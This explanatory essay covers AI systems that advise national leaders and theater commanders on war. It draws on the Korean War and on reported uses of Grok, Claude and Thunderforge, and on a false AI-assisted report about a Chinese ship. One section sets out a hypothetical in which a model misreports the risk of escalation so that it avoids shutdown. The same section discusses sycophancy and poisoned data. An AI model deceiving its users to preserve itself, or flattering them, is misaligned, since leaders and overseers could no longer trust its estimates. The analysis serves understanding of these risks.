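# AI advisers to national leaders and theater commanders in war

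## Who decides on war, and what an adviser does

An AI adviser on war is a computer system that gives estimates, options or recommendations to the people who decide whether and how to fight, but cannot itself order or move forces. Those people may be a president or prime minister, a war cabinet (the small group of ministers who run a war together), or a theater commander (the officer who directs all forces in a large region and answers to the national leadership). Armed forces have used computers for narrower calculations for decades, but a leader can now type a question about a war in ordinary language and get an answer. In December 2025, President Trump reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, according to a TIME report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro,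 Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*.

How much an adviser's answer matters depends on which decision it informs and which part of that decision the adviser supplies. Both questions are much older than AI, and the Korean War illustrates them well.

### One war at four levels

Soldiers and officials sort wartime decisions by level. At the tactical level, units fight battles. At the operational level, commanders combine battles into campaigns. At the strategic level, senior officers and officials turn the government's goals into military aims for a theater. At the political level, the government decides whether to fight, for what goals, with which allies, and on what terms to stop.

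Official doctrine divides the levels of war a little differently from country to country. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) also has four levels, but it splits strategy into a theater level for combatant commanders and a national level, where the government sets policy goals and global strategy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) has only three levels and treats strategy as the means of carrying out policy. The theater commander works where war and politics meet, and American officers have had little written guidance about that position. A writer for NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, found only one paragraph on theater strategy in the joint planning manual.

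The Korean War involved decisions at all four levels within a few weeks. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States led a force under the United Nations flag to push it back, with General Douglas MacArthur as theater commander in Tokyo. In September he landed X Corps at the port of Inchon, behind the North Korean lines. The fight for Seoul, which X Corps had taken by the 26th, was tactical. What the corps should do next was an operational question, and MacArthur himself decided on another landing from the sea. How far north different troops could go was a strategic question, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent him instructions about it on 27 September. Whether to invade North Korea at all was a political question, because the original aim had been to drive the invaders back over the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and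 crossing it meant trying to unify the country by force.

The Army's official historian, whose work Korean War Online reproduces, judged the X Corps decision "completely military" and the decision to invade the North mainly political. He thought MacArthur played a large part in both.

On paper, it is fairly clear who decides on war. Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, through a process that also involves officers, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and democratic institutions (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, *Integrators at war*, 2026). In a parliamentary system, these leaders are typically a cabinet or a smaller war cabinet. In the United States in 1950, President Truman made the decision and never asked Congress for a declaration of war.

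In practice, the levels of decision-making overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that political necessity may at times lead those at the top to direct individual tactical actions, bypassing operational commanders. A commander can also make what is in effect a political decision. On 24 October 1950, MacArthur ordered his field commanders to drive north with all their forces and lifted a restriction on the use of non-Korean troops. According to the history at Korean War Online, this conflicted with the Joint Chiefs' instructions of 27 September, which had set the limit "as a matter of policy". His order about where troops could go was therefore also a decision about how much to risk war with China. An adviser who helps a theater commander with apparently military questions may well be working on political ones.

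### Escalation, alliances, war termination

Most decisions above the battlefield belong to one of these three families.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict, or in the type of weapons used. The resort to force is the step from peace to war, when a state decides to begin or join one. The crossing of the 38th parallel in October 1950 widened the geographic scope of the Korean War. According to Historydraft's *Korean War* page, MacArthur could operate in the North only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered, neither power had announced that it would, and there was no threat to counter his operations militarily. Somebody had to judge whether a given warning amounted to a threat, so permission to escalate depended on an estimate.

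Alliance decisions settle who fights alongside whom and how much a government will compromise to keep its partners. By February 1951 the Chinese army had driven the UN forces out of North Korea, and those forces were fighting their way back towards the 38th parallel, which MacArthur still had authority to cross. Several UN members were uneasy about a second invasion. On 23 February Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked the Secretary of Defense to consider a new directive limiting the advance, according to the history at Korean War Online. He gave the allies' worry as his reason, not the state of the front.

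War termination covers the decisions and the bargaining that end a war. The U.S. State Department's *Consideration of a cease-fire; the question of the 38th parallel*, a published collection of diplomatic papers from February to April 1951, puts the cease-fire, a proposed presidential statement on Korea and the decision to dismiss MacArthur under one heading, and the three were connected. Truman was preparing a statement that would have signalled a readiness to talk. Before Truman issued it, MacArthur published his own message on 24 March, belittling China's military strength and offering to meet the enemy commander. Truman shelved his statement and dismissed MacArthur on 11 April. Armistice talks began that July, and the armies fought for two more years while the negotiators bargained.

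### The steps of advising

An adviser may do one or more of several jobs: choosing what to report, estimating how likely things are, listing options, recommending one of them, and drafting the text used to carry out the decision. Each job gives the adviser some leverage, meaning how much it can change outcomes by influencing decisions.

On 15 October 1950 Truman flew to Wake Island in the Pacific to get what his statement called "firsthand information and ideas" from MacArthur (Truman Library 1950). American troops had crossed the 38th parallel some days earlier, and the main open question was whether China would enter the war.

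Reporting is an easily overlooked part of advising because it doesn't feel like advice. In early October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Someone has to decide whether such a warning goes into a president's briefing, and how prominently. At the Wake Island conference later that month, Chinese entry "came up almost incidentally", according to an interviewee at the National Security Archive. *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950) lists ten people at the table, including generals, diplomats and an admiral but no head of an intelligence service.

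Asked what chance there was of a Chinese or Soviet intervention, MacArthur replied "very little", according to Bonita Gilbert's *Truman MacArthur Conference* page. He gave no number or range and didn't say what evidence would change his mind. His listeners seem to have heard something firmer. Teaching American History's *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur*, which records his private talk with Truman that morning, has him assuring the president that the Chinese would not attack, and the interviewee at the National Security Archive said that Truman took it as a guarantee. Even a small chance of war with China should have weighed a good deal, but it had come to be treated as no chance at all.

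An adviser who draws up a leader's options shapes the decision by leaving some out. In Korea in 1950, Truman could in principle have stopped the advance at the narrow waist of the peninsula, allowed only Korean troops to go up to the border, or let MacArthur advance to the border with all his forces. An adviser who offers only three ways of advancing to the border has more or less made the decision already, though the leader who picks one will still feel that he chose.

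By advice, most people mean a recommendation. Recommending may be the easiest step to resist, since a recommendation is presented as an opinion that others can answer. It is harder to resist when nobody in the room objects. In his statement after the conference, Truman praised the "very complete unanimity of view" that had let everyone finish quickly.

The wording of a draft can affect decisions about war. On 7 October 1950 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for "all appropriate steps" to "ensure conditions of stability throughout Korea". The phrase doesn't mention a border or an army. According to the history at Korean War Online, the Joint Chiefs had already sent MacArthur the draft and told him that the US government considered it to support operations north of the parallel. A country could therefore vote for stability while MacArthur read the same words as permission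 to advance. Wording also mattered, on a smaller scale, in the letters exchanged after Wake. When MacArthur wrote to Truman on 30 October (MacArthur 1950, *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Harry Truman*), the White House aide George Elsey suggested a reply that called the army's progress "most remarkable" and offered hearty congratulations. Chinese troops were already fighting UN units by then, so a president who signed such a draft would miss a chance to ask about them.

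In late November the Chinese attacked in strength and drove the UN armies out of the North. One conversation does not fully explain that defeat. The UN armies had already crossed into the North before MacArthur gave his answer, and he commanded the troops as well as advising on them, which no AI adviser does. At most, his answer took away a reason to slow down.

Software can do any of these jobs. Müller and colleagues describe three levels of analysis that it can take over. Junior staff would otherwise spot enemy vehicles in images, trained analysts would find patterns in movements or communications, and senior analysts would build scenarios and suggest courses of action. Using software at the lowest level is no safer, because if it misses a column of trucks in an image, the trucks will also be missing from the scenarios and recommendations.

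### Machines that start wars and machines that advise

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) separates two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war, a distinction the same two scholars of international politics first set out in 2024 in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. The first is automated self-defense, in which a system works out and carries out, on its own, an action that amounts to starting a war. Their examples are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic responses to a cyber attack. The second is decision support, in which the system supplies predictions or recommendations and people remain the "final arbiters" of whether to fight.

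An AI adviser provides decision support, which governments can leave unrestricted even when they promise not to automate a decision. They have been willing to rule out automation where they fear it most. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Erskine and Miller find almost no support anywhere for fully automating those decisions. But a person who keeps the final say may still form a view from a machine's estimate, and Erskine and Miller expect the people making these decisions to use AI more and more. They acknowledge that this prediction, published in January 2026, is speculative. They base it on how far decision support had already spread into courts, hospitals and aviation, and on governments' fear of falling behind their rivals.

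### Four ways advice can be bad

Suppose a prime minister asks an AI system whether a neighbouring great power will join the war if the army crosses a certain river. The system answers that this is very unlikely, when in fact it is quite likely. At least four things could explain that answer.

The simplest explanation for an AI adviser giving a prime minister false information is error. The system may have had no reports from the valley where a neighbour's divisions were gathering at night, or its information may have stopped some months ago. WIRED found a similar error on 3 January 2026, the day US forces captured Venezuela's president, when it asked several chatbots about the event. One replied, in the excerpt on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* page, that there had been no such invasion and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Erskine and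 Miller object to calling this a mistake. A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, so in their view a false output is the design working as intended, though this distinction doesn't help the prime minister.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, as courtiers have always done. Here the prime minister had typed that the neighbour was surely bluffing and that one more push would finish the war. If a worried foreign minister had asked the question, the same system might have answered one in three.

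Steering means that someone has deliberately skewed the output. A developer with a stake in the war might have tuned the model to play down the war's risks, or an intruder might have planted forged reports in the files the system searches. Erskine and Miller point out that states increasingly depend on private companies, which have commercial motives, for military capabilities of this sort. Müller and colleagues see integrators, the specialists who fit a finished system into a government's existing machinery, as a safeguard, but integrators are also one more group of people with access to the system.

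A misaligned system pursues aims that differ from those of the people it should serve, without any outsider directing it. Suppose training has left a model with a strong tendency to keep itself in use, and headquarters will shut it down when the war ends. The model estimates a high probability that the neighbour will enter the war, but it reports a low one because a longer war would keep it running. Erskine and Miller worry more that leaders will mistake imitated judgment for real judgment and hand over responsibility, and they set aside the fear of systems that escape human control. The two worries are more closely connected than they allow, since a leader who has stopped judging for himself would be easier for a misaligned adviser to mislead.

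The cause of bad advice matters because the remedies differ. Better data helps against error but does nothing about a system whose reports are deliberately slanted. Finding the cause is hard, though, when it is hard even to establish that the advice was bad. Müller and colleagues contrast advice on war with codes and ciphers. A government can discover that its cipher is broken when the enemy acts on the messages, but nobody can know what would have happened if a government had not gone to war. Events can still disprove some advice. MacArthur said there was "very little" chance of Chinese intervention in Korea, and the Chinese army proved him wrong within weeks because the advance went on. Müller and colleagues' own example, a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of the other side's troop movements, is harder to judge. After the strike, nobody can observe whether the other side would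 have attacked.

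## Reported uses by national leaders and theater commands

Historians know roughly what MacArthur told Truman about China because Bradley's record of the Wake Island conference survives, but nobody has published a comparable record of a leader's exchange with an AI system. An unnamed official who was in the room with the president described the best-known case, and four unnamed people who knew about a military operation described the most dangerous one. The leaders and officers who have spoken openly about their chatbots have described less dangerous uses.

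### Trump's questions to Grok

TIME published the first account of the Grok conversation on 1 October 2026 in Cortellessa's profile of Trump, *What Trump Has Built* (2026). Political Wire reprinted the passage the same day in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). Musk had returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for what TIME called a "clandestine" meeting, and Trump spent hours there asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. American forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

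Trump ordered the raid the following month. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January, and people celebrated in the streets. TIME cited "officials" as saying that Trump afterwards thought Grok was "ingenious", but did not say they were at the meeting. TIME printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), a post on a little-known news site.

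This account omits who typed the question, how Trump worded it and whether he asked for more. It also omits what the intelligence agencies had already told him on the same point and whether he had made up his mind by then.

Grok estimated how the public would react. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) pointed out that TIME did not report that the chatbot recommended the raid. The estimate was easy because Maduro was known to be unpopular, and "many" would have been correct even if only one Venezuelan in ten had gone out to dance. It was harder to predict whether the army would fight and who would govern afterwards, and the mood of the crowds settled neither question. After the raid, Trump announced that Washington would take control of the country during a transition, and power in Caracas passed to Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president.

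The celebrations were weak evidence that Grok was ingenious. A correct forecast is evidence of a good adviser only if a worse one would probably have got it wrong, and any regular newspaper reader would have got this one right. If Trump concluded that Grok was ingenious anyway, its easy answer would matter most the next time he asked it something hard.

The answer may have helped to cause the raid, since Trump gave the order within weeks, but preparations had begun long before the question. According to El Español, Trump watched special forces train for an assault on Maduro's bunker in June 2025. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* reports that by the time of the meeting, the United States was running a maritime blockade and an operation against drug cartels, and had designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation. Trump may therefore have been seeking reassurance more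 than information.

However, presidents order preparations for many operations that never happen, and fear of a hostile population is a common reason for holding back. If that fear was Trump's last doubt, Grok's answer removed it, much as MacArthur's answer of "very little" removed a reason to slow down in 1950. There is no public evidence of what Trump was thinking before and after Grok's answer, so this can't be settled.

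Some later accounts have been less careful. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* described reporting that suggested the Grok sessions had inspired the operation. An AFP story in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), was closer to the evidence, reporting no sign that the chatbot had determined the operation.

This case differs from ordinary chatbot use because Musk, who owns the company that trains the model, sat with the president as the president questioned it. Musk could have suggested questions or explained away an awkward answer, although nobody has said that he did either. There was also some reason to question the model itself, since Grok had praised Hitler in July 2025, and two members of Congress have since blamed that on adjustments Musk made. None of this shows that anyone skewed the answer about Venezuela, which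 was conventional, but it does mean that someone could have steered the answer without breaking into the system.

### The letter from Congress

The two members were Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees. On 28 October 2026 they wrote to Trump to ask whether he had "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok to carry out his duties. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they argued that everything he and his staff typed into chatbots on official business, and every reply, falls under the Presidential Records Act. That 1978 law makes a president's official papers public property.

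Their demand covered more than one evening in December. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on ten subjects. They wanted to know whether the companies could store White House questions or train models on them, which rules kept classified information out of chatbots, and whether anything had already gone wrong. They also asked for a description of Trump's own use, including any in front of outsiders such as Musk.

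Part of the letter makes a constitutional argument. Raskin and Garcia complained that Trump had "consulted Grok — but not Congress" about sending forces to Venezuela. The legal question would be the same if Trump had not used a chatbot. Truman, who had only human advisers, did not ask Congress for a declaration of war in 1950 either.

The letter lists two other episodes, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship and an American strike on an Iranian school. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the strike killed 123 children. Raskin and Garcia presented all three episodes as AI misuse, but nobody has tied Grok to either the ship or the school, and the school strike concerns targeting, not advice to a leader.

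In response, a White House official told Politico, which had obtained the letter first, that "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law". In that statement, the official did not say whether the conversation took place or whether the White House counts chatbot exchanges among the required records. Raskin and Garcia belong to the minority in the House, so they can request a briefing but cannot compel one by themselves.

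If a record of the December exchange survives, it would answer several of the open questions, including what Trump asked and on which day. The record may not be in the White House. Nobody has reported whose account or device he used, and if it was Musk's, xAI may have the log. Even a full transcript would show what Trump read but not how much he cared about it.

The question itself was sensitive information. A president who asks how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president reveals to anyone who can read the log that he is considering it. The harm here was probably small, because the threat to Maduro was hardly a secret. A question about a surprise attack, or about the lowest terms a government would accept in peace talks, would be far more useful to an enemy. Raskin and Garcia also raised this concern, warning of "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties".

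### Other governments

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. After criticism in Sweden, his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

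Kristersson's questions have no known link to war, but his case matters because he reported the use himself and described it as a habit, not a single occasion. Sweden is a NATO member, so in a Baltic crisis he would face alliance decisions within hours. Asking a model to argue the opposite is sensible because it helps counter the model's tendency to agree with the user, but it is unknown whether he would keep doing so under pressure.

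The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An analyst can ask, for example, how a leader would respond to a blockade, and then ask follow-up questions. The chatbot is for analysts rather than the president, but an estimate based on its answers could reach him under an analyst's name.

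A tool that simulates a foreign leader can at best reflect what the agency has collected about that person. That can be useful, since few analysts remember every speech a leader has given. The tool is weakest when the leader has not yet decided. In early October 1950 Mao was still arguing with his colleagues about whether to send troops into Korea, so any answer from a simulated Mao would have been a guess at a decision he had not finally made. A fluent answer in Mao's manner would not have shown that uncertainty unless the designers had taken care to include it.

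The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described private Chinese firms that use AI to track American forces from open data. One of them, Jing'an Technology of Hangzhou, claimed to have tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of aircraft in the weeks before the war with Iran. It also released, and later deleted, what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers. These are the company's claims about its own product. Tracking ships is also reporting at the lowest level, well short of advising a government on whether to fight.

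Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system built on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The system is a laboratory planning aid, and there is no sign that a commander has relied on it. Its speed is not evidence that the assessments were good. None of this shows what Chinese leaders ask chatbots in private. Americans learned about Trump's question because an official talked to a magazine, and a Chinese official would take a far greater risk by doing the same.

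### Inside theater headquarters

An AI adviser suits a theater command better than a president's office because the command's staff spend months writing plans for possible wars, and much of that work is moving information from one document to another. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a project called Thunderforge to speed up this planning. Scale AI leads it, with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril as partners. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, and European Command.

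Thunderforge combines language models with simulations and wargames, which are simulated conflicts in which people or, here, software agents choose the moves. Its announced uses include designing campaigns, dividing resources across a theater and what the Pentagon calls strategic assessment. These uses cover an adviser's work of listing options, estimating how each would go and drafting the plan. The commander would still choose, but from courses of action that the software had helped to write and to test in simulations. If the plans and the simulations shared a wrong assumption, the simulations would not reveal it.

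Indo-Pacific Command has used Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff practise running a war without moving many troops. Such an exercise can show whether officers find a tool usable and how much time it saves them, but not whether the plans would have worked, because no real enemy responds to them.

Major General William Taylor, then leading the Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an Army conference in Washington in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He said he wanted to make better decisions as a commander. His remark drew more attention than anything described above, with headlines saying he used ChatGPT for key command decisions, and the Army later issued a clarification. Taylor was not a theater commander. The Eighth Army is the American army force within a larger command in Korea, and a more senior general would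 direct a war there. The remark is good evidence that a senior officer close to a tense border liked consulting a chatbot, but no public account connects it to a particular military decision.

The best evidence of use in an actual war concerns Central Command, the theater command for the Middle East. Press reports in early March 2026 said that it was using Claude, Anthropic's model, in the war with Iran to assess intelligence, simulate battle scenarios and choose targets. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, also relayed American reports that Claude had helped with the January operation that captured Maduro. If both those reports and TIME's are right, two companies' models were used at different levels in the same raid, Grok to assess how a country would react and Claude in some part of carrying it out.

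Claude is part of a larger system called Maven, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which urges readers to look at the organisation around the model as well as the model itself. The phrase "Central Command used Claude" can therefore wrongly suggest an admiral typing a question, as Trump did. An assessment that reaches the commander through such a system has passed through software and several officers, and he may not know which sentences a model drafted. There is no public account of any answer that he acted on.

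Anthropic seems to have had limited knowledge of how its model was used. After the raid on Caracas, it asked Palantir, the defense software company, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled being shocked to discover how much his department relied on one supplier. A public dispute followed, and the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead.

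Angelo (2026) reported in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* that American forces striking Iran kept using Anthropic's AI after Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. This suggests that a president who orders the removal of an AI adviser cannot expect it to be gone the same day. A few days of continued use doesn't show that a command could not do without the model, because large organisations need time to replace software, especially during a war.

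In June 2026 the Pentagon's head of AI said that the department had used Gov Grok, a government version of Grok, in the Iran war to support the deployment of forces and the selection of targets, according to El Español. An official's statement on the record is better evidence than an anonymous one. Unlike much of what AI does in war, deciding where to send forces across a theater is also a commander's job. But the word "support" leaves the most important point unclear, since it could mean anything from formatting a shipping schedule to proposing where an aircraft carrier should go.

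### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program circulated in the American military. A chatbot had helped to write it. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and several outlets have repeated CNN's account at length.

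The error began with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Information about the manifest came from the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave this information to a chatbot, which combined material from open sources with secret intercepted communications held in government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

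Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

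The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because its format implies that a trained person has taken steps such as comparing sources and marking how confident he is. Once software can produce the format without those steps, the format no longer shows that anyone took them. Mixing sources may also have misled people. A reader who saw open material and secret intercepts behind the same claim could have taken them for two separate confirmations, when one system had interpreted both.

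CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Which kind of chatbot it was may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly rebranded copies of commercial ones, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. It is unclear from these accounts who ordered the interception, whether Trump knew of it, or what made the officials look again.

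The claim that the boarding would have started a war was one person's judgment. In a milder precedent from 1993, the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors opened its containers in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. A boarding by armed troops during a regional war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, because a frightened crew or a nearby warship could have turned a mistake into a firefight. Even then, war would probably have required further bad decisions on both sides.

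The *Yinhe* case is also the best objection to blaming the chatbot, because American intelligence got a Chinese ship's cargo wrong in 1993 without a language model, and analysts have long misread cargo lists. Events moved faster in 2026. The 1993 accusation went through diplomats and took weeks, but this time aircraft were flying before anyone had checked the source. Some of that haste came from the war, but some of CNN's sources thought the tools had also put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence faster. One of them said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". These sources also thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools' output.

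Error is the most likely explanation for the false identification. Sycophancy is also possible, because nobody has published the analyst's question, and a leading one such as "could this be part of a nuclear program?" would encourage the model to say yes. Nothing in the accounts points to steering or to a misaligned system. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's conclusion that people acting on false information from AI are a more immediate danger than AI escaping control. That is a fair reading of this incident. However, a deliberately false claim could have spread the same way, from an analyst's screen into a standard report and then to the forces, and nobody was checking for either mistakes or deliberate falsehoods until the last moment.

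Officials caught the mistake, but one source told CNN that such fabrications were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, and officials who know the systems said there is no single standard for checking what AI produces. The errors that become known are mostly those that somebody caught, so this case doesn't show how often the final check fails.

### Whether any answer decided a war

The ship incident came closer to an armed clash because of AI than any of the leaders' conversations did, though no commander is reported to have asked a machine for advice. The officers who sent the aircraft thought they were reading an analyst's work, and could honestly have said that morning that they did not rely on an AI adviser. Counting the leaders who consult chatbots, as Raskin and Garcia's letter tries to do, will therefore miss some of AI's influence, perhaps most of it.

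Leaders' consultation of AI and its use inside commands are now reasonably well documented. Kristersson and Taylor described their own use, a Pentagon official has described the use of Grok on the record, and TIME's account of Trump's conversation has not been denied, though it is thinly sourced. No case shows that an AI's advice decided a war. Showing that would require the question, the answer and good reason to think that the leader would otherwise have chosen differently. In the Venezuela case, the rehearsal took place half a year before the question was asked. There are reports of what Claude did after the war with Iran began, but none that an AI system's estimate led Trump to start it. The false report about the ship did change what armed forces were doing, perhaps for a few hours, before people stopped it.

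These cases are a skewed sample, though, because reporters hear about raids and near misses, and companies publicise their successes. If a chatbot's pessimistic estimate had persuaded a leader to drop a plan, there would be no operation to investigate and probably no story.

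## Proposals for AI advice on escalation, alliances and ending wars

People who propose AI advice on war usually want help with harder questions than Trump's about the mood in Venezuela, such as what a frightened enemy will do, whether allies will stay in a war, and which terms would end it. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that researchers were testing AI for drafting peace agreements, preventing nuclear war and monitoring ceasefires. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said there that the practice was still in its infancy. Much of the case for such advice rests on thought experiments, with a few prototypes and one game, and there is a discouraging Soviet precedent.

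### Escalation and an enemy's fear

In a crisis, a leader who sees the other side moving forces has to judge whether it is preparing to attack or fears being attacked. The two look much alike from outside, and a leader who mistakes fear for aggression may respond in a way that makes the fear worse. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two scholars of international politics, think AI could help. Their brief appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy advice for the UN Secretary-General. They want leaders to have what they call security dilemma sensibility, which means that leaders are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and recognise that they may have helped cause it.

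A president might ask such an adviser which of his own side's moves in the past month could have looked threatening to the enemy's leaders. Wheeler and Holmes expect an AI to find patterns in historical and current data that analysts overlook, and they consider its lack of emotion useful alongside human empathy. They warn that leaders who rely on it too much may neglect the personal contact that builds trust.

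They support the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983 in which allied staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Able Archer is a good test because American analysts misjudged it. Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during the exercise. Yet in May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that has since been declassified, concluded that Soviet fear of war had been real and that the agencies' estimates had understated the risk.

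The board's remedy was for analysts to write out each main explanation of the evidence, in this case Soviet propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear of an American first strike. They should then estimate how likely each one was and how much harm would follow from rejecting it if it were true. Even an analyst who thought real fear the least likely explanation would have seen that wrongly dismissing it was the most dangerous mistake. An AI could do this for every warning that reaches a leader, without the fatigue or attachment to earlier estimates that can affect human analysts. This seems a better use of AI than asking it for a single forecast.

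An AI adviser would still need evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published secret speeches from 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, warned of a surprise attack. In 1983 outsiders mostly had angry public statements, which American analysts treated as propaganda, and a model trained on those analysts' reports would probably have learned to do the same. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the same two crises to argue that an AI trained on the doctrine of the day might have launched nuclear weapons where people held back. That argument concerns an AI with the power to decide, which Wheeler and Holmes don't propose, but the problem with the training material applies to an adviser too.

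Other proposals would use AI to forecast an adversary's next move. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants models to rate strike options by their chance of ending a conflict or provoking a nuclear reply. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, would treat the ratings as one input among several, and he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, outlines a possible system with separate models for escalation, military effectiveness, the enemy's perceptions and ways to end the war. These models would give a leader several distinct opinions only if they were trained on different material. Otherwise their advice would be correlated, with assessments agreeing because they share a source. The models' judgment may also be unreliable, since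 at least one of the AI players made nuclear threats in every one of the 21 nuclear crises described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes the most modest claim, which may also be the strongest. It suggests that AI in early warning and intelligence could give leaders more time. The advisory board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had ten minutes or less to choose a response after confirming an incoming attack, so even five more minutes would have helped a lot. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, is more cautious. He wants governments to restrict what they use AI warning data for, and to give priority to tasks such as verifying arms control agreements.

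### The KGB's computer model

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was finding it harder to judge the balance of power with the United States, so it had military and economic specialists build a computer model to help. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could not provide such evaluations without such a model. The Politburo approved, and the program, called VRYAN after the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", began in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

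The analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack without warning if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. They therefore measured strength and took Soviet weakness as a sign of danger.

About 200 KGB employees then entered fresh figures into the program, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret ones on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the program used more than 40,000 weighted elements. The specialists reportedly chose them from the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War, even though a new war might last only a few hours.

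The program combined all this into one number, which gave Soviet power relative to an American level fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the country would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. If the number fell below that, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. By 1984 the number was 45.

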